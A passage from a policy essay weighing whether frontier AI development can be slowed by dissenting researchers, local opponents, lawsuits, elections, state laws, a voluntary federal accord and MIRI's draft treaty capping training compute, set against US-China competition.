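Dissenters at AI companies have evidence that their employers can't easily dismiss, but they lack most of the other conditions that helped earlier dissenters. Their employers have eager customers and close rivals, and no outside body routinely decides whether a company may train a model. Amodei has proposed giving the government power to block dangerous training and releases, which would give dissenters someone to appeal to.

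Unlike most weapons scientists, AI researchers can take their skills to a competitor. Amodei asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them. He says those companies become much more interested in a practice after a few recruits have mentioned it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes this approach but suspects that some candidates praise a practice mainly to show that they would fit in. Competition for recruits can improve how companies behave, but a researcher who leaves one frontier developer for another still helps to build frontier models.

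### Neighbours, courts and voters

Local opponents can affect AI development directly because data centres need land and power. They have already blocked or delayed some large American projects. But a company that loses one site can often build at another, whereas Chariot's opponents had to protect only one creek. Unless local campaigns succeed in many places at once, they will mostly delay new computing capacity and make it more expensive.

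On 12 November, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, seeking to block further development of the most advanced models. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development*, the suit relies on California's laws against unfair business practices and cites warnings from the companies' own leaders about the danger to humanity. Halting an entire industry would require a very broad reading of those laws, so the suit will probably fail. Even if it succeeded, the order would not bind Chinese developers.

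The midterm elections may matter more. Democrats won both houses of Congress, and candidates from both parties campaigned on job losses, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* concludes that AI decided few races but that strong AI legislation is now much more likely. President Trump would still have to sign it.

Opponents of the American supersonic airliner only had to persuade Congress not to renew its funding. Private investors pay for frontier AI, so opponents now have to get a new law through both houses and past the president, and if Congress does nothing, development continues. Companies can also more easily make concessions on the issues that came up in the elections, because they could pay for their own power stations and restrict children's use of chatbots without training fewer models.

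### What governments have agreed to

The federal government has so far relied on voluntary promises. On 29 September Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". The White House is considering making the accord binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. A binding version could give auditors real authority, but an audit checks whether a company follows its procedures and does not limit the size of its models.

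The AI laws in California, New York and Illinois also set no cap on training compute or capability. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act adds similar duties from January 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*, and Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028. New York's fine for a first violation is at most $1 million, about what Anthropic spent on computing and infrastructure every 13 minutes in the summer of 2026. But the laws create records that a later law setting limits would need.

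The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants a worldwide halt, has drafted a treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al., 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would ban training runs of more than 10<sup>24</sup> operations. GPT-4 probably took about twenty times that many, and Anthropic's Mythos perhaps a thousand times.

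The treaty's inspectors would mainly count chips. Countries would track them and move every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips into monitored facilities. An H100 can perform about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second. A hidden cluster of 16, with each chip running at 40 percent of that speed, would need about five years to reach the cap. A cheater would therefore have to combine many small clusters, which would make the work slower and easier to discover.

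Better methods could make a fixed compute cap ineffective. After another tenfold gain like the recent one from post-training, a run below the cap could match one that used to need 10<sup>25</sup> operations. MIRI's draft treaty therefore also bans some research, but a few people with laptops are much harder to monitor than a data centre. Inspections would also conflict with security. Anthropic delayed its model partly to protect it from theft, but the treaty would have foreign inspectors check how its chips were being used.

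Like battleships, large clusters of chips are expensive and fairly easy to count, which favours a treaty. But governments found it easier to agree to give up weapons that had little use, and AI is very useful. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for their treaty does not yet exist.

China has shown some concern. Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned in November that an explosion in AI's abilities could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. The United States and China have also taken steps towards a hotline for AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. A hotline would help them handle an accident, but neither government has publicly offered to cap training.

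A country might also slow down to avoid a war. If China believed that the United States was about to gain a permanent military advantage through AI, it would have a reason to attack American data centres. American restraint would weaken that reason, because China would lose less by waiting. Lifland wants an immediate pause partly to show China that the United States is serious about a deal. For this to work, China must be able to see that the Americans have slowed down. A delay to one company's pretraining would not reassure China much if research continued in private. If China used the time to overtake the United States, the Americans would have the same reason to fear waiting.

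### Will competition defeat all of them?

In each case, a developer that holds back is worse off, and its rivals may benefit. A company that delays loses part of its lead, and one that respects a shared limit can lose to one that cheats. A company's researchers can resign, but a competitor will hire them. Even a strict American law would leave Chinese developers free to catch up. Truman approved the hydrogen bomb after his advisers agreed that the Soviet Union could build one, and AI companies have closer rivals than he did.

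Faster research increases competitive pressure. If METR is right that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before, a three-month lead is now worth about six months of progress at the old pace. Companies that want to set an example also add to the competition. Amodei argues that Anthropic can raise the industry's standards more effectively by being at the frontier. Mowshowitz replies that this strategy also encourages Anthropic's rivals to build superintelligence faster.

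The argument against any company or country holding back alone is strong, but it does not rule out all restraint. Anthropic accepted a small but real risk of losing ground to its rivals. The battleship treaty of 1922 restrained several determined competitors for fourteen years. A federal law could do something similar for American companies, and would leave them a lead of 6 to 12 months over China to use for safety work. Such a law looks possible after the midterms, but far from certain. Delays by single companies will probably last weeks or a few months.

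The United States could slow down for much more than a year only if it had a longer lead or China agreed to slow down too. A longer lead could make China more or less willing to agree. In 1946 the Soviet Union rejected a plan that would have left it permanently behind in atomic weapons, but in 1922 Japan accepted a smaller fleet because it expected to do worse in an open race.
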